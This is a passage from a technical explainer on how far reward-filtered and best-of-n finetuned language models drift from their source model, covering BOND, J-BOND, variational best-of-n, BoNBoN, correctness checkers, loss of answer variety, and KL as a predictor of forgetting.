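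A restart makes it harder to choose a reference point for measuring drift. In the DeepSeek-R1 and Hy-Embodied pipelines, one model writes the answers and another learns from them. A calculation based on the filter gives the distance from the model that wrote the answers, which had already moved away from the base model during reinforcement learning. If drift is measured from the base model instead, much of it may reflect learning to answer in the right format, because a pretrained model does not yet behave as an assistant. A saved copy of an early finetuned version is probably a more useful fixed reference for later rounds.

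Published descriptions rarely give enough detail to work out how far a model drifted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that in each round Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model and kept the one its reward model preferred. By the best-of-n formula, the selected answers drifted 1.4 to 2.4 nats from that round's model, but this doesn't show the total drift from the first round's model. Lambert writes that rejection sampling usually ends with finetuning the starting checkpoint, but notes that developers' methods for choosing prompts and reward models and for ordering the rounds are poorly documented.

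## Training a model to imitate best-of-n: BOND and related methods

RAFT and Llama 2 finetune on best-of-n winners as ordinary examples, which doesn't guarantee that the model ends up close to the best-of-n distribution. Because developers can calculate this distribution's probabilities, several later methods train the model to match it. If training succeeds, one answer from the new model is as good as the best of n from the source model, so developers don't have to draw n answers for each prompt.

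### A target whose drift is set in advance

An answer's best-of-n probability depends only on its source probability and its rank. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive it by subtraction. The winner ranks no higher than a given answer if all n draws rank no higher, and it ranks strictly lower if all n rank strictly lower. The probability that the winner is the answer itself is therefore

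(share of source output ranked at or below it)ⁿ − (share ranked strictly below it)ⁿ.

Suppose the source model writes a particular answer with probability 0.1, and that answer outranks 80% of what the model writes. Best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.25, about 2.5 times as often as the source model does. The formula assumes that no two answers share a rank, so developers need a fixed rule for breaking ties.

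Choosing n thus sets the intended drift before training begins. By the best-of-n formula, that drift is at most 1.20 nats for n = 8 and 3.17 nats for n = 64. With a KL penalty, the drift that β = 0.1 produces depends on how widely the rewards vary, so developers usually learn it only by training.

### Forward and backward KL as training losses

Supervised finetuning on the winning answers minimises forward KL, KL(best-of-n ‖ model), so RAFT already trains the model towards the best-of-n distribution. Backward KL, KL(model ‖ best-of-n), averages over the model's own answers. Both are zero only when the model matches the best-of-n distribution, but they rank imperfect models differently.

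Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, the source model answers "Sydney" 40% of the time, "Canberra" 30% of the time, and with the long correct paragraph 30% of the time. The two correct answers earn the same reward, and the filter chooses between them at random. Best-of-4 returns "Sydney" only if all four samples are "Sydney", which happens 2.6% of the time, so the target gives each correct answer a probability of 48.7%. The table compares the source model before finetuning with a model that answers "Canberra" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 1% of the time.

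| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained source model | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| "Canberra" 98% of the time | 1.58 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lower for the untrained model, although it is wrong 40% of the time, because the model that always says "Canberra" almost never writes the paragraph that makes up half of the target. Backward KL is lower for the model that always says "Canberra", because nearly everything it writes is common under the target. Training on backward KL may therefore make a model concentrate on a few good answers and lose variety, while training on forward KL may make it spread its probability too widely and keep some bad answers.

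The two losses also differ in what they imply about drift. Without ties, and with u as an answer's quantile under the source model, backward KL equals

KL(model ‖ source) − (n − 1) × (average of log u) − log n.

The first term is drift from the source model, so lowering backward KL means trading drift against rank. Minimizing backward KL is equivalent to optimizing the usual reinforcement learning objective with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Because log u is never positive, rearranging shows that the model's drift is at most its backward KL plus log n. For example, if a model's backward KL from the best-of-8 target is at most 0.5 nats, it has drifted at most 2.58 nats from the source model.

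Forward KL offers no such limit. A model could imitate best-of-8 perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise write one particular string of 200 gibberish tokens, each with a log-probability of −10 nats under the source model. Its forward KL would be only 0.01, because the target contains no gibberish and the model gives every other output only 1% less probability than the target does. Its drift from the source would be more than 20 nats. A low supervised loss on the winners, even held-out ones, therefore does not show that the finetuned model has stayed near its source.

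### Estimating quantiles

Backward KL requires the quantile of every answer the model writes during training. *BOND* estimates an answer's quantile by drawing other answers to the same prompt from the source model and counting how many score no higher. Its first experiments used 16 of these source-model answers per prompt.

Errors in this estimate matter more as n grows, because the target raises the quantile to the power n − 1. With 16 draws, the estimate for an answer at the 90th percentile has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. An estimate one standard error too low, at 82.5%, makes the answer's target probability too low by a factor of 1.3 for n = 4 and 3.7 for n = 16.

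Amini and colleagues calculated quantiles before training and tested how many draws this required. For each of 5,000 prompts, they compared the reward distribution estimated from a smaller sample with the one from 600 draws. With 250 draws, a statistical test found no difference for any prompt. With five, it found a difference for only 6% of prompts, but this is weak evidence that five draws are enough, because a test on so small a sample can detect only very large errors. In training runs with n = 10, using 32 draws per prompt gave results competitive with those from more draws and took ten minutes on one GPU.

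Drawing even 32 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute when there are millions of prompts. *BOND* also trains a language model to predict an answer's quantile from its text, which worked about as well as counting. The paper calls this version naive and tests it only on summarisation.

### Mixing the two directions

BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of forward and backward KL. Minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised finetuning on best-of-n winners drawn from the source model. For the backward KL, the model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, with a reward based on the estimated quantile.

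The researchers tested the mixture on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, using T5, an older Google language model. They trained it to imitate best-of-n for n = 4, 8 and 16, using forward KL alone, backward KL alone, or both with equal weights. Equal weights reduced both divergences, whereas training on one alone did little to reduce the other. Equal weights also raised the model's answers to about the same reward quantiles as backward KL alone, while forward KL alone, which is ordinary finetuning on winners, fell further short of the target reward level.

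The researchers conjecture that the quantile reward helps protect against reward hacking, because it rewards the model more for avoiding bad answers than for reaching the highest scores. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median raises log u by 3.9, but moving it from the median to the very top adds only 0.7. The protection is at best partial, because best-of-n implicitly uses the same reward and still over-optimised in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

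### J-BOND and its moving anchor

Imitating best-of-n with a large n requires many samples and accurate quantile estimates, so the researchers use a small n in repeated rounds. They train the model to imitate best-of-n sampling from an anchor, which begins as a copy of the source model, then replace the anchor with the trained model and repeat. The rounds compound, so even n = 2 can take the model as far from the source as developers want. On XSum, runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, while repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 kept gaining reward. Both approaches gained essentially the same reward for a given KL from the source, so repetition increased reward only by letting the model move further from the source.

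J-BOND, the practical version, replaces the anchor gradually. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two.
2. The forward part trains the policy on whichever anchor answer has the higher reward.
3. The backward part gives the policy's own answer a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. It then subtracts the log ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's.
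4. An optional extra term penalises KL divergence from the anchor, with a strength γ that developers choose separately.
5. After updating the policy, the training program moves the anchor's weights a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's.

J-BOND uses −log 16 in place of log u, which two samples cannot estimate well. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −2.77/4 = −0.69, which is exactly log 0.5. The average is also close to the correct value for poor answers, at −2.25 instead of −2.30 for the 10th percentile. The match is worse for good answers. At the 90th percentile the average is −0.03 instead of −0.11, so the reward barely differs between a good answer and an excellent one.

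With η = 0.02, the anchor is a running average of past policies whose average age is about 49 steps. The researchers compared this with copying the policy into the anchor every 50 steps. They trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 7 billion parameters, once with each kind of anchor, both times without the extra KL term. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but KL from the source model grew significantly more slowly with the running average. They show the gap in training curves but don't quantify it, and with only one run of each kind, it is unclear how much the gap would vary between runs. They attribute the slower growth to weight averaging, which reduces random variation between steps. If so, some of the drift in the other run came from noise that did not increase the reward.

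The separate KL term had a similar effect in tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With η = 0.05, the researchers tried γ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Larger values of γ slowed the model's movement away from the source and could improve the reward at a given KL. A faster anchor made the reward rise more quickly.

They also compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, at four values of β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL than any of the REINFORCE runs. The reward model used in training also measured this result, so it could reflect more efficient over-optimisation, but the researchers also ran tests that did not use the reward model. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, J-BOND's best checkpoint scored 54.2% and REINFORCE's 45.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 31.2% and 26.6%. The differences on two other benchmarks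 were about one point. When Google's Gemini model compared the answers with those of three rival models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND's average was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE's. The extra reward did not come at the expense of general ability, though people might not notice much improvement in the answers.

Google also used J-BOND outside these experiments. The *BOND* preprint lists Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 among the open models finetuned with it.

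### Why a moving anchor does not limit total drift

J-BOND's KL terms measure distance from the anchor, which moves with the policy during training. If the policy exactly imitated best-of-2 from each successive anchor, its KL from the latest anchor would always be 0.19 nats. By the rule for repeated rounds, its KL from the source model would be 5.9 nats after ten anchors and 12.9 after twenty. In the Gemma 7B experiment, KL from the source model rose roughly linearly throughout training.

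Raising γ or lowering η slows the drift but does not stop it, because neither pulls the policy back towards the source. If the reward stopped improving, the anchor would catch up with the policy and the penalty would shrink to zero, however far the policy had moved from the source. A penalty measured from the fixed source model keeps growing as the policy moves away, and eventually outweighs any further gain in reward.

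The researchers see it as an advantage that J-BOND's users don't have to choose a regularisation strength in advance, but developers must instead decide when to stop training. A running average is a good way to smooth training, though a team that wants a hard limit on drift has to set one separately.

### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues minimise backward KL alone, using PPO and a fixed source model. They call the method variational best-of-n, after variational methods in statistics, which fit a simple distribution to a complicated one in the same way. Raising n adds no training compute, because n appears only as a number in the loss. The choice of n also sets the limit on drift. At n = 1 the target is the source model, and as n grows the target approaches the single highest-scoring answer.

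In their first test, they finetuned a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They ran each method about 32 times with different strengths and random seeds, then found the Pareto front, the models that no other model beat on both score and KL. The table gives each method's share of the front.

| Method | Share of front for win rate | Share of front for average reward |
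|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Variational best-of-n did well on both measures, whereas DPO and PPO each did well on one. The shares do not reflect the size of each win, so a method can earn a large share through many narrow wins. Actual best-of-n sampling did better than every trained model.

Amini and colleagues tried supervised finetuning on best-of-n winners, with 16 values of n from 10 to 600, and found that the models drifted too far for the reward they earned. The best-of-n distribution itself drifts at most 5.4 nats from the source model, even at n = 600, so any drift beyond that came from training. The comparison with variational best-of-n is slightly unfair to supervised finetuning, which was tested only from n = 10, while variational best-of-n started from n = 1. The result still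 supports the concern that a filter's drift may be a poor guide to the drift of a model finetuned on its output.

A second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, used a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters for training and a different one with 6.9 billion for evaluation. Variational best-of-n with n = 100 clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures (0.25 and 0.5) and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. The separate evaluation model makes this better evidence of real improvement than the film-review results, although reward models built for the same task can share mistakes. The experiment compared only one setting of each method and plotted results by temperature instead of KL, so it does not show which method improved more for the same amount of drift.

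*BOND* compares J-BOND with a version of variational best-of-n on Gemma 7B, with n from 4 to 512, and finds that J-BOND gained more reward for the same KL. Full quantile estimates were impractical, so the variational version used J-BOND's two-sample reward, which probably handicapped it. In the variational version, both comparison answers always come from the original source model. A policy whose answers reach the source's 90th percentile loses to both only 1% of the time, so it would receive almost no signal about how to improve.

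### The highest win rate at each KL

Best-of-n is also close to the best possible target for win rate against the source model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove this in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* by finding the optimum and comparing best-of-n with it.

An answer at quantile u beats a fresh source answer with probability u. Maximising win rate at a fixed drift is therefore the familiar KL-regularised problem with u as the reward, and its solution multiplies each answer's source probability by exp(c·u) and rescales. The constant c sets the drift. Ignoring ties and repeated answers, the optimal policy has

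win rate = 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c

drift = c × (win rate) − log((eᶜ − 1)/c).

The table shows the highest win rate achievable at the same drift as best-of-n, calculated with these formulas. For comparison, it also includes a threshold filter with the same drift.

| n | Drift (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible | Threshold filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
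| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 85.0% |

At the same KL divergence from the source model, the gap in win rate between best-of-n and the best possible reweighting of answers is always less than one percentage point, and it is largest at n = 2. A team whose goal is win rate therefore has almost nothing to gain from replacing best-of-n with another reweighting rule that drifts equally far.

As in the earlier comparison of filters, the reward used to select the answers also determines which answers win. The result therefore shows that little of best-of-n's drift comes from changes that don't affect the proxy reward, but the rest of the drift may not improve true quality.

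### BoNBoN

To train a model towards this target, Gui and colleagues use the worst of the n answers as well as the best. For a perfect imitation of best-of-n, they calculate how much training should raise the log probability of the best answer relative to the worst, on average. The amount is

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 1 nat for n = 2 and 18.2 nats for n = 8. One part of the loss is the squared difference between the model's actual change and this value. Because n fixes the value, developers do not have to tune a β.

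Used alone, this pairwise loss has the same weakness as DPO's, because a model can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. In practice, the lost probability tended to shift to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary supervised loss on the best answer.

Gui and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts, with n between 2 and 8. BoNBoN achieved higher win rates for a given KL or change in length than DPO and a related method, IPO. Models trained with those methods matched its win rate only by drifting much further, in some cases nearly doubling the length of answers. Supervised finetuning on the winners alone barely improved on the source model. Amini and colleagues instead found that it caused excessive drift, but in both studies the winners-only models gained much less relative to their drift than best-of-n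 did.

These experiments could not reveal over-optimisation because the researchers used the same existing reward model to relabel their data and to judge the wins. They treated its scores as the truth, so the proxy had no errors to exploit. BoNBoN's small share of the front in Amini and colleagues' film-review test is another reason for caution, and so far each team has found its own method best.

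Gui and colleagues also found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect. They argue that KL is hard to estimate from limited samples, and that a model trained against the estimate may learn to exploit its errors. But even the exact KL could be small after a large change in length. If a tenth of the source model's answers are at least twice the usual length, a model that writes only those answers has a KL of just 2.3 nats from the source model, although readers would notice the difference at once.

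## Filtering for correct answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker that accepts or rejects each answer. It may compare a final number with a known solution, run a program against tests, or verify a formal proof step by step. The checker acts as a threshold filter with only two scores, so the accepted answers' drift from the source model depends only on how often that model's answers pass.

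### Drift from the pass rate

The ideal filtered distribution is the source model restricted to accepted answers. As with any threshold filter, its drift is log(1/w), where w is the share of the source model's answers to a prompt that pass. A pass rate of 50% implies 0.69 nats, 10% implies 2.30 and 1% implies 4.61. Filtering doesn't change the proportions among accepted answers, so if the source model writes one correct proof twice as often as another, that proof is still twice as likely after filtering.

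Hard prompts account for most of the average drift. Suppose the source model passes 90% of the time on 90 prompts and 1% of the time on ten others. With one accepted answer per prompt, the average drift is 0.56 nats, and the ten hard prompts contribute 83% of it. If developers replace ten of the easy prompts with hard ones, the average rises to 1.01 nats, although the checker is no stricter. The average drift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of prompts. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting drift separately for prompts in different ranges of pass rate.

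Hard prompts can also dominate training. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) considers a procedure that samples until it finds a set number of correct answers, then trains on them. On average, each step moves the model toward a higher log pass rate. The slope of the log is one divided by the pass rate, so a small gain counts 50 times as much on a prompt with a 1% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the same weighting and reports that rejection sampling did significantly worse than five reinforcement learning methods in one experiment. One of the five used the same weights but compared each answer with the others in its group, so the weighting alone probably doesn't explain the poor result.

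*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) describes how an earlier method, DART-Math, gives difficult questions more attempts so that easy ones don't dominate the accepted answers. This gives difficult questions more weight, which raises the average drift per kept answer but doesn't change the drift for any single question.

### Checker errors and lucky guesses

When the checker is right, drift towards accepted answers is the purpose of training. A model that starts at 1% correct on a prompt needs a KL divergence of at least 4.61 nats from the source model on that prompt to become fully reliable. A limit of 3 nats would cap its accuracy there at about 77%. Drift can still be harmful if the checker makes mistakes, if correct answers come from bad reasoning, or if the model's answers become less varied.

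Even a small error rate in the checker matters on hard prompts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 1% of wrong ones. If half of the source model's answers to a prompt are correct, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if only 1% are correct, half of the accepted answers are wrong. The errors also make the drift look smaller on the harder prompt, because the checker accepts 2% of answers instead of 1%, which implies a KL divergence of 3.9 nats instead of 4.6.

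*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tests reinforcement learning with a very weak checker, which treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter open model, accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 7.8% to 3.3%. On the 2024 problems, single-attempt accuracy barely changed, but the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 35.5% to 14.9%.

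A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Suppose the source model reasons soundly on 5% of its attempts at a four-option question and guesses on the rest. The checker accepts all of the sound answers and a quarter of the guesses, so 83% of the accepted answers are guesses. The drift is 1.25 nats, compared with 3.0 nats for a filter that accepts only sound reasoning. Low drift may therefore mean that the checker accepts too many answers with unsound reasoning. Proof assistants such as Lean, which verify every step of a formal proof, largely avoid this problem.

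### Why a yes-or-no reward needs a KL term

Even with a perfect checker, many different models can earn the maximum reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always writes the same correct proof earns the same reward as one that writes every correct proof in the source model's proportions. So does a model that writes any other mixture of correct proofs. A reinforcement learning objective based only on the reward therefore ranks all these models equally.

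A KL term breaks the tie. Each correct answer's source probability is w times its target probability, so for any model that is always correct,

drift = log(1/w) + KL(model ‖ filtered target).

Among models that write only correct answers, the one that matches the filtered target drifts least from the source model, so a KL term favours it. This model keeps the source model's relative probabilities for correct answers. With a positive β, the best policy still writes some wrong answers, but it approaches the filtered target as β falls towards zero.

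The right β depends on the source model's pass rate. For a target accuracy of 90%, Dymetman calculates a β of 0.23 when the model passes 10% of the time and about twice that when it passes half the time. He suggests that developers choose the accuracy they want and calculate β from it.

Reducing β works as described only if the model can represent the filtered target. Dymetman's counterexample uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The source model passes 35% of the time. The model being trained conditions each token only on the one before it, so it generates the last token without access to the first. It can still pass every time, for example by always copying the previous token. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered target gives almost half of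 its probability to the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

Under forward KL, which supervised finetuning minimizes, the best model of this restricted kind stays much closer to the filtered target but passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the source model. The collapse under small β appeared with all eight random source models that Dymetman tried. A large language model is far less restricted, so the example demonstrates a mechanism but not how strong it is in practice.

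### Fixed and fresh training samples

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Dymetman co-wrote, applies this reasoning to rejection-sampling finetuning. Sampling from the source model and discarding wrong answers produces samples from the filtered target, so supervised training on them minimises forward KL. However, the training set is finite, so the model can overfit it. The method also discards many of the source model's samples on hard prompts.

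Their alternative, α-DPG, samples from the updated model instead. In its simplest form (α = 0), it weights each sampled answer by

target probability / current probability − 1.

Suppose the filtered target gives a correct answer a probability of 5%. If the current model produces that answer 1% of the time, the answer's weight is 4, and training makes it more common. If the current model produces it 10% of the time, its weight is −0.5, and training tends to make it rarer even though it is correct. Wrong answers always have a weight of −1. The program caps large weights at 10 and subtracts from each answer's weight the average weight of the other answers to the same prompt.

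The method raises the ratio to the power 1 − α, so a larger α shrinks the differences in weight between correct answers. Near α = 1, every correct answer has almost the same weight, and the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. Developers can therefore use α to choose how much accuracy to trade for variety.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs, on about 10,000 solvable problems. They held out 200 more for testing and sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. They compared α-DPG with several reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of its group. Premise variety in the table is the entropy of the earlier theorems the model chooses to cite, and a higher value means more variety.

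| Model | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Premise variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

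GRPO without a KL penalty gained almost 15 points in single-attempt accuracy, but it solved 11 fewer problems than the source model with 256 attempts per problem. α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved four more than the source model, a difference that could easily be chance. GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty came close to that α-DPG model on both accuracy measures, and its proofs were slightly more varied. A version of GRPO that favours unlikely correct answers scored 67.7% with one attempt and 86.0% with 256, about the same as α-DPG with α = 0.9. The results are stronger evidence for protecting variety than for any particular method of doing so.

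Kruszewski and colleagues did not include rejection-sampling finetuning in the comparison. The result for α = 0 shows what the same forward KL objective achieves with fresh samples, but the experiments don't measure how much a fixed pool would hurt performance.

They also examined 16 proofs from each model for a single problem. The model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times. The source model assigned high probability to this proof and to the other models' proofs, so checking the average log probability under the source model would have missed the collapse.

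### Measuring variety among correct answers

Researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, to check for lost variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends comparing the finetuned model's pass@256 with the source model's, and reporting pass@1 as well because one can rise while the other falls. But for a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, so it doesn't change if the model produces fewer distinct proofs but is correct just as often.

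Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found such a case with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on 1,500 school mathematics problems, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised finetuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight. Both models had a pass@32 of about 97%, but the supervised model's correct solutions were more varied, with 51% of their three-word sequences unique, compared with 44% for GRPO.

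The supervised model's extra variety did not improve its accuracy. It got 57% on one attempt, slightly below the starting model, while GRPO reached 63%. On hard competition problems it scored about 3 points below the starting model, and adding a KL penalty changed little. Training only on correct answers can therefore lower accuracy without narrowing the output. However, choosing the shortest correct answer is a second filter on top of the checker, so choosing randomly among correct answers might have given a different result.

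Total entropy can mislead in the other direction. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a model's entropy into the variety of its correct answers, the variety of its wrong answers and a small term for uncertainty about whether it will answer correctly. In their experiments, wrong answers were usually several times more varied than correct ones. Entropy therefore falls as accuracy rises, even if the model keeps every correct solution.

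Repeated training can also reduce variety through sampling noise alone. In the Canberra example, if the model writes each answer half the time, eight samples split evenly in only 27% of cases. A model that fits any other split exactly has less variety, and the next round starts from that model. Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, that repeatedly training a model on its own samples lowers its expected entropy even without a filter.

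### Comparing measured drift with the pass rate

A model can drift much further than its filtered target by overfitting the accepted answers. Suppose half of the source model's answers to a prompt pass, so the target's drift is 0.69 nats. If the finetuned model memorises one accepted answer of 200 tokens, to which the source model gave an average log probability of −0.3 per token, its accuracy is perfect but its drift is 60 nats.

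For a model that is always correct, any drift above log(1/w) is its KL divergence from the filtered target. Most finetuned models still make mistakes, so they need a different baseline. If the model is correct a share m of the time, Dymetman shows that its smallest possible drift is

m · log(m/w) + (1 − m) · log((1 − m)/(1 − w)).

| Source pass rate | Minimum drift at 50% accuracy (nats) | At 90% | At 100% |
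|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |

Suppose a model's accuracy on a prompt rises from 1% to 30%, with a measured drift of 2.5 nats. The improvement required only 0.78 nats. The other 1.7 nats came from shifts in probability among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, so drift can be larger than necessary even when it is well below the 4.61 nats of the filtered target.

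Developers can make the comparison in four steps:

1. Estimate the source model's pass rate on each prompt and group prompts with similar rates. Include some prompts from outside the training set.
2. Sample fresh answers from the finetuned model, check them and measure its drift.
3. Calculate the minimum drift for each group and subtract it from the measured drift.
4. Look at the excess in each group. If it is much larger on the training prompts than on similar new ones, the model has probably overfitted the kept answers.

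Pooling easy and hard prompts before the calculation makes the minimum too low and the excess too high, which is another reason to keep the groups separate.

The same samples can be used to measure how much the distribution of correct answers has changed. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions of correct answers is the average log ratio of the finetuned model's probability to the source model's, over correct answers only, minus log(m/w), where m is the finetuned model's accuracy and w is the source model's. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and the average log ratio is 2.6, then log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 of it comes from better accuracy. The remaining 2.0 nats come from a shift in probability among correct answers. This may be a harmless change in wording, so developers still need to read some answers and count the distinct solutions.

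Huang and colleagues use this divergence as a penalty in reinforcement learning, and apply it only to correct answers. For each correct answer, they take the log ratio and subtract the average for the correct answers to the same prompt. If three correct answers have log ratios of 2, 2 and 2, none is penalized, because all three have become more probable by the same factor. If the log ratios are 5, 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty pushes the first answer's probability down and the other two up.

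They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on MATH for up to 20 epochs. Their penalty preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and gave consistently higher accuracy. Models trained with no penalty were more accurate on problems similar to the training set, but their performance collapsed on much harder ones.

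## Predicting forgetting from KL, and choosing data under a drift limit

Finetuning can weaken abilities that the training prompts never use, and the reward can't be used to detect this because it is computed only on answers to those prompts. A model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code while its reward keeps rising. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Measuring it directly means testing everything the source model could do, which is impossible for a general-purpose model. If drift on the training task predicted forgetting, developers could estimate it from prompts they already have.

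### Forgetting and KL on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found such a link in *RL's Razor*. They finetuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing correct calls to other software. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can.

On each task, the researchers compared reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, with supervised finetuning on answers from other models. For mathematics, they sampled up to 16 answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the correct result.

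They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the other scores nearly unchanged. Supervised finetuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but weakened other abilities, most sharply after training on mathematics.

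Finding out what predicts forgetting took many more training runs, so the researchers built a small version of the problem. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each measure of how much the network changed, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

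| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL on digits, source model first | 96% |
| KL on digits, finetuned model first | 93% |
| Total variation distance on digits | 80% |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Size of the change in internal activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

A single curve relating forgetting to KL fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning. Shenfeld and colleagues emphasise KL(source ‖ finetuned), but it predicts forgetting only slightly better than drift, which is KL(finetuned ‖ source).

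For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. KL is therefore a useful warning, but two models with the same KL can still differ noticeably in what they forget. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates, and they caution that nobody has tested the link on the largest models.

### Training on the model's own answers

Unlike ordinary supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning trains on answers from the current model (on-policy data) and also learns from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

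| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | Supervised finetuning | SimPO |

Both on-policy methods forgot little and reached a given accuracy with less KL. SimPO, which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers, behaved like supervised finetuning. The benefit therefore came from the on-policy data, not from the incorrect answers.

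1–0 Reinforce is reward-filtered finetuning with fresh samples at every update. Its good result suggests that supervised learning on filtered answers need not cause much forgetting.

The digit experiment gave further support. The researchers found the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the source network, which, as with any correctness filter, is the source network's own distribution restricted to correct labels. Supervised training on labels from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

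A language model can overfit its reward-filtered answers, though, and the chemistry comparison did not test training on a fixed set sampled once from the source model.

### What a small KL guarantees

A standard inequality limits how much damage a small KL can do. Suppose every answer to a prompt has a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The change in the average score cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance in turn, so

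change in average score ≤ √(KL/2).

In the Canberra example, best-of-2 raises the probability of the long answer by 0.25. The drift is 0.131 nats, which bounds the increase at 0.256, so the bound can be almost exact.

| KL for the whole answer (nats) | Largest possible change in average score |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

A score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is useless when the KL exceeds 2 nats. The inequality holds for KL in either direction, so developers can use the smaller value, but for long answers both will often be too large to give a useful bound.

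The bound also applies only to the prompts on which developers measured KL. A KL of 0.02 nats on chemistry questions does not bound the change on coding requests. To guarantee that a model has kept an ability, developers need to measure KL on prompts that use it. Putting the average KL over those prompts into the formula gives a bound on the average change in score.

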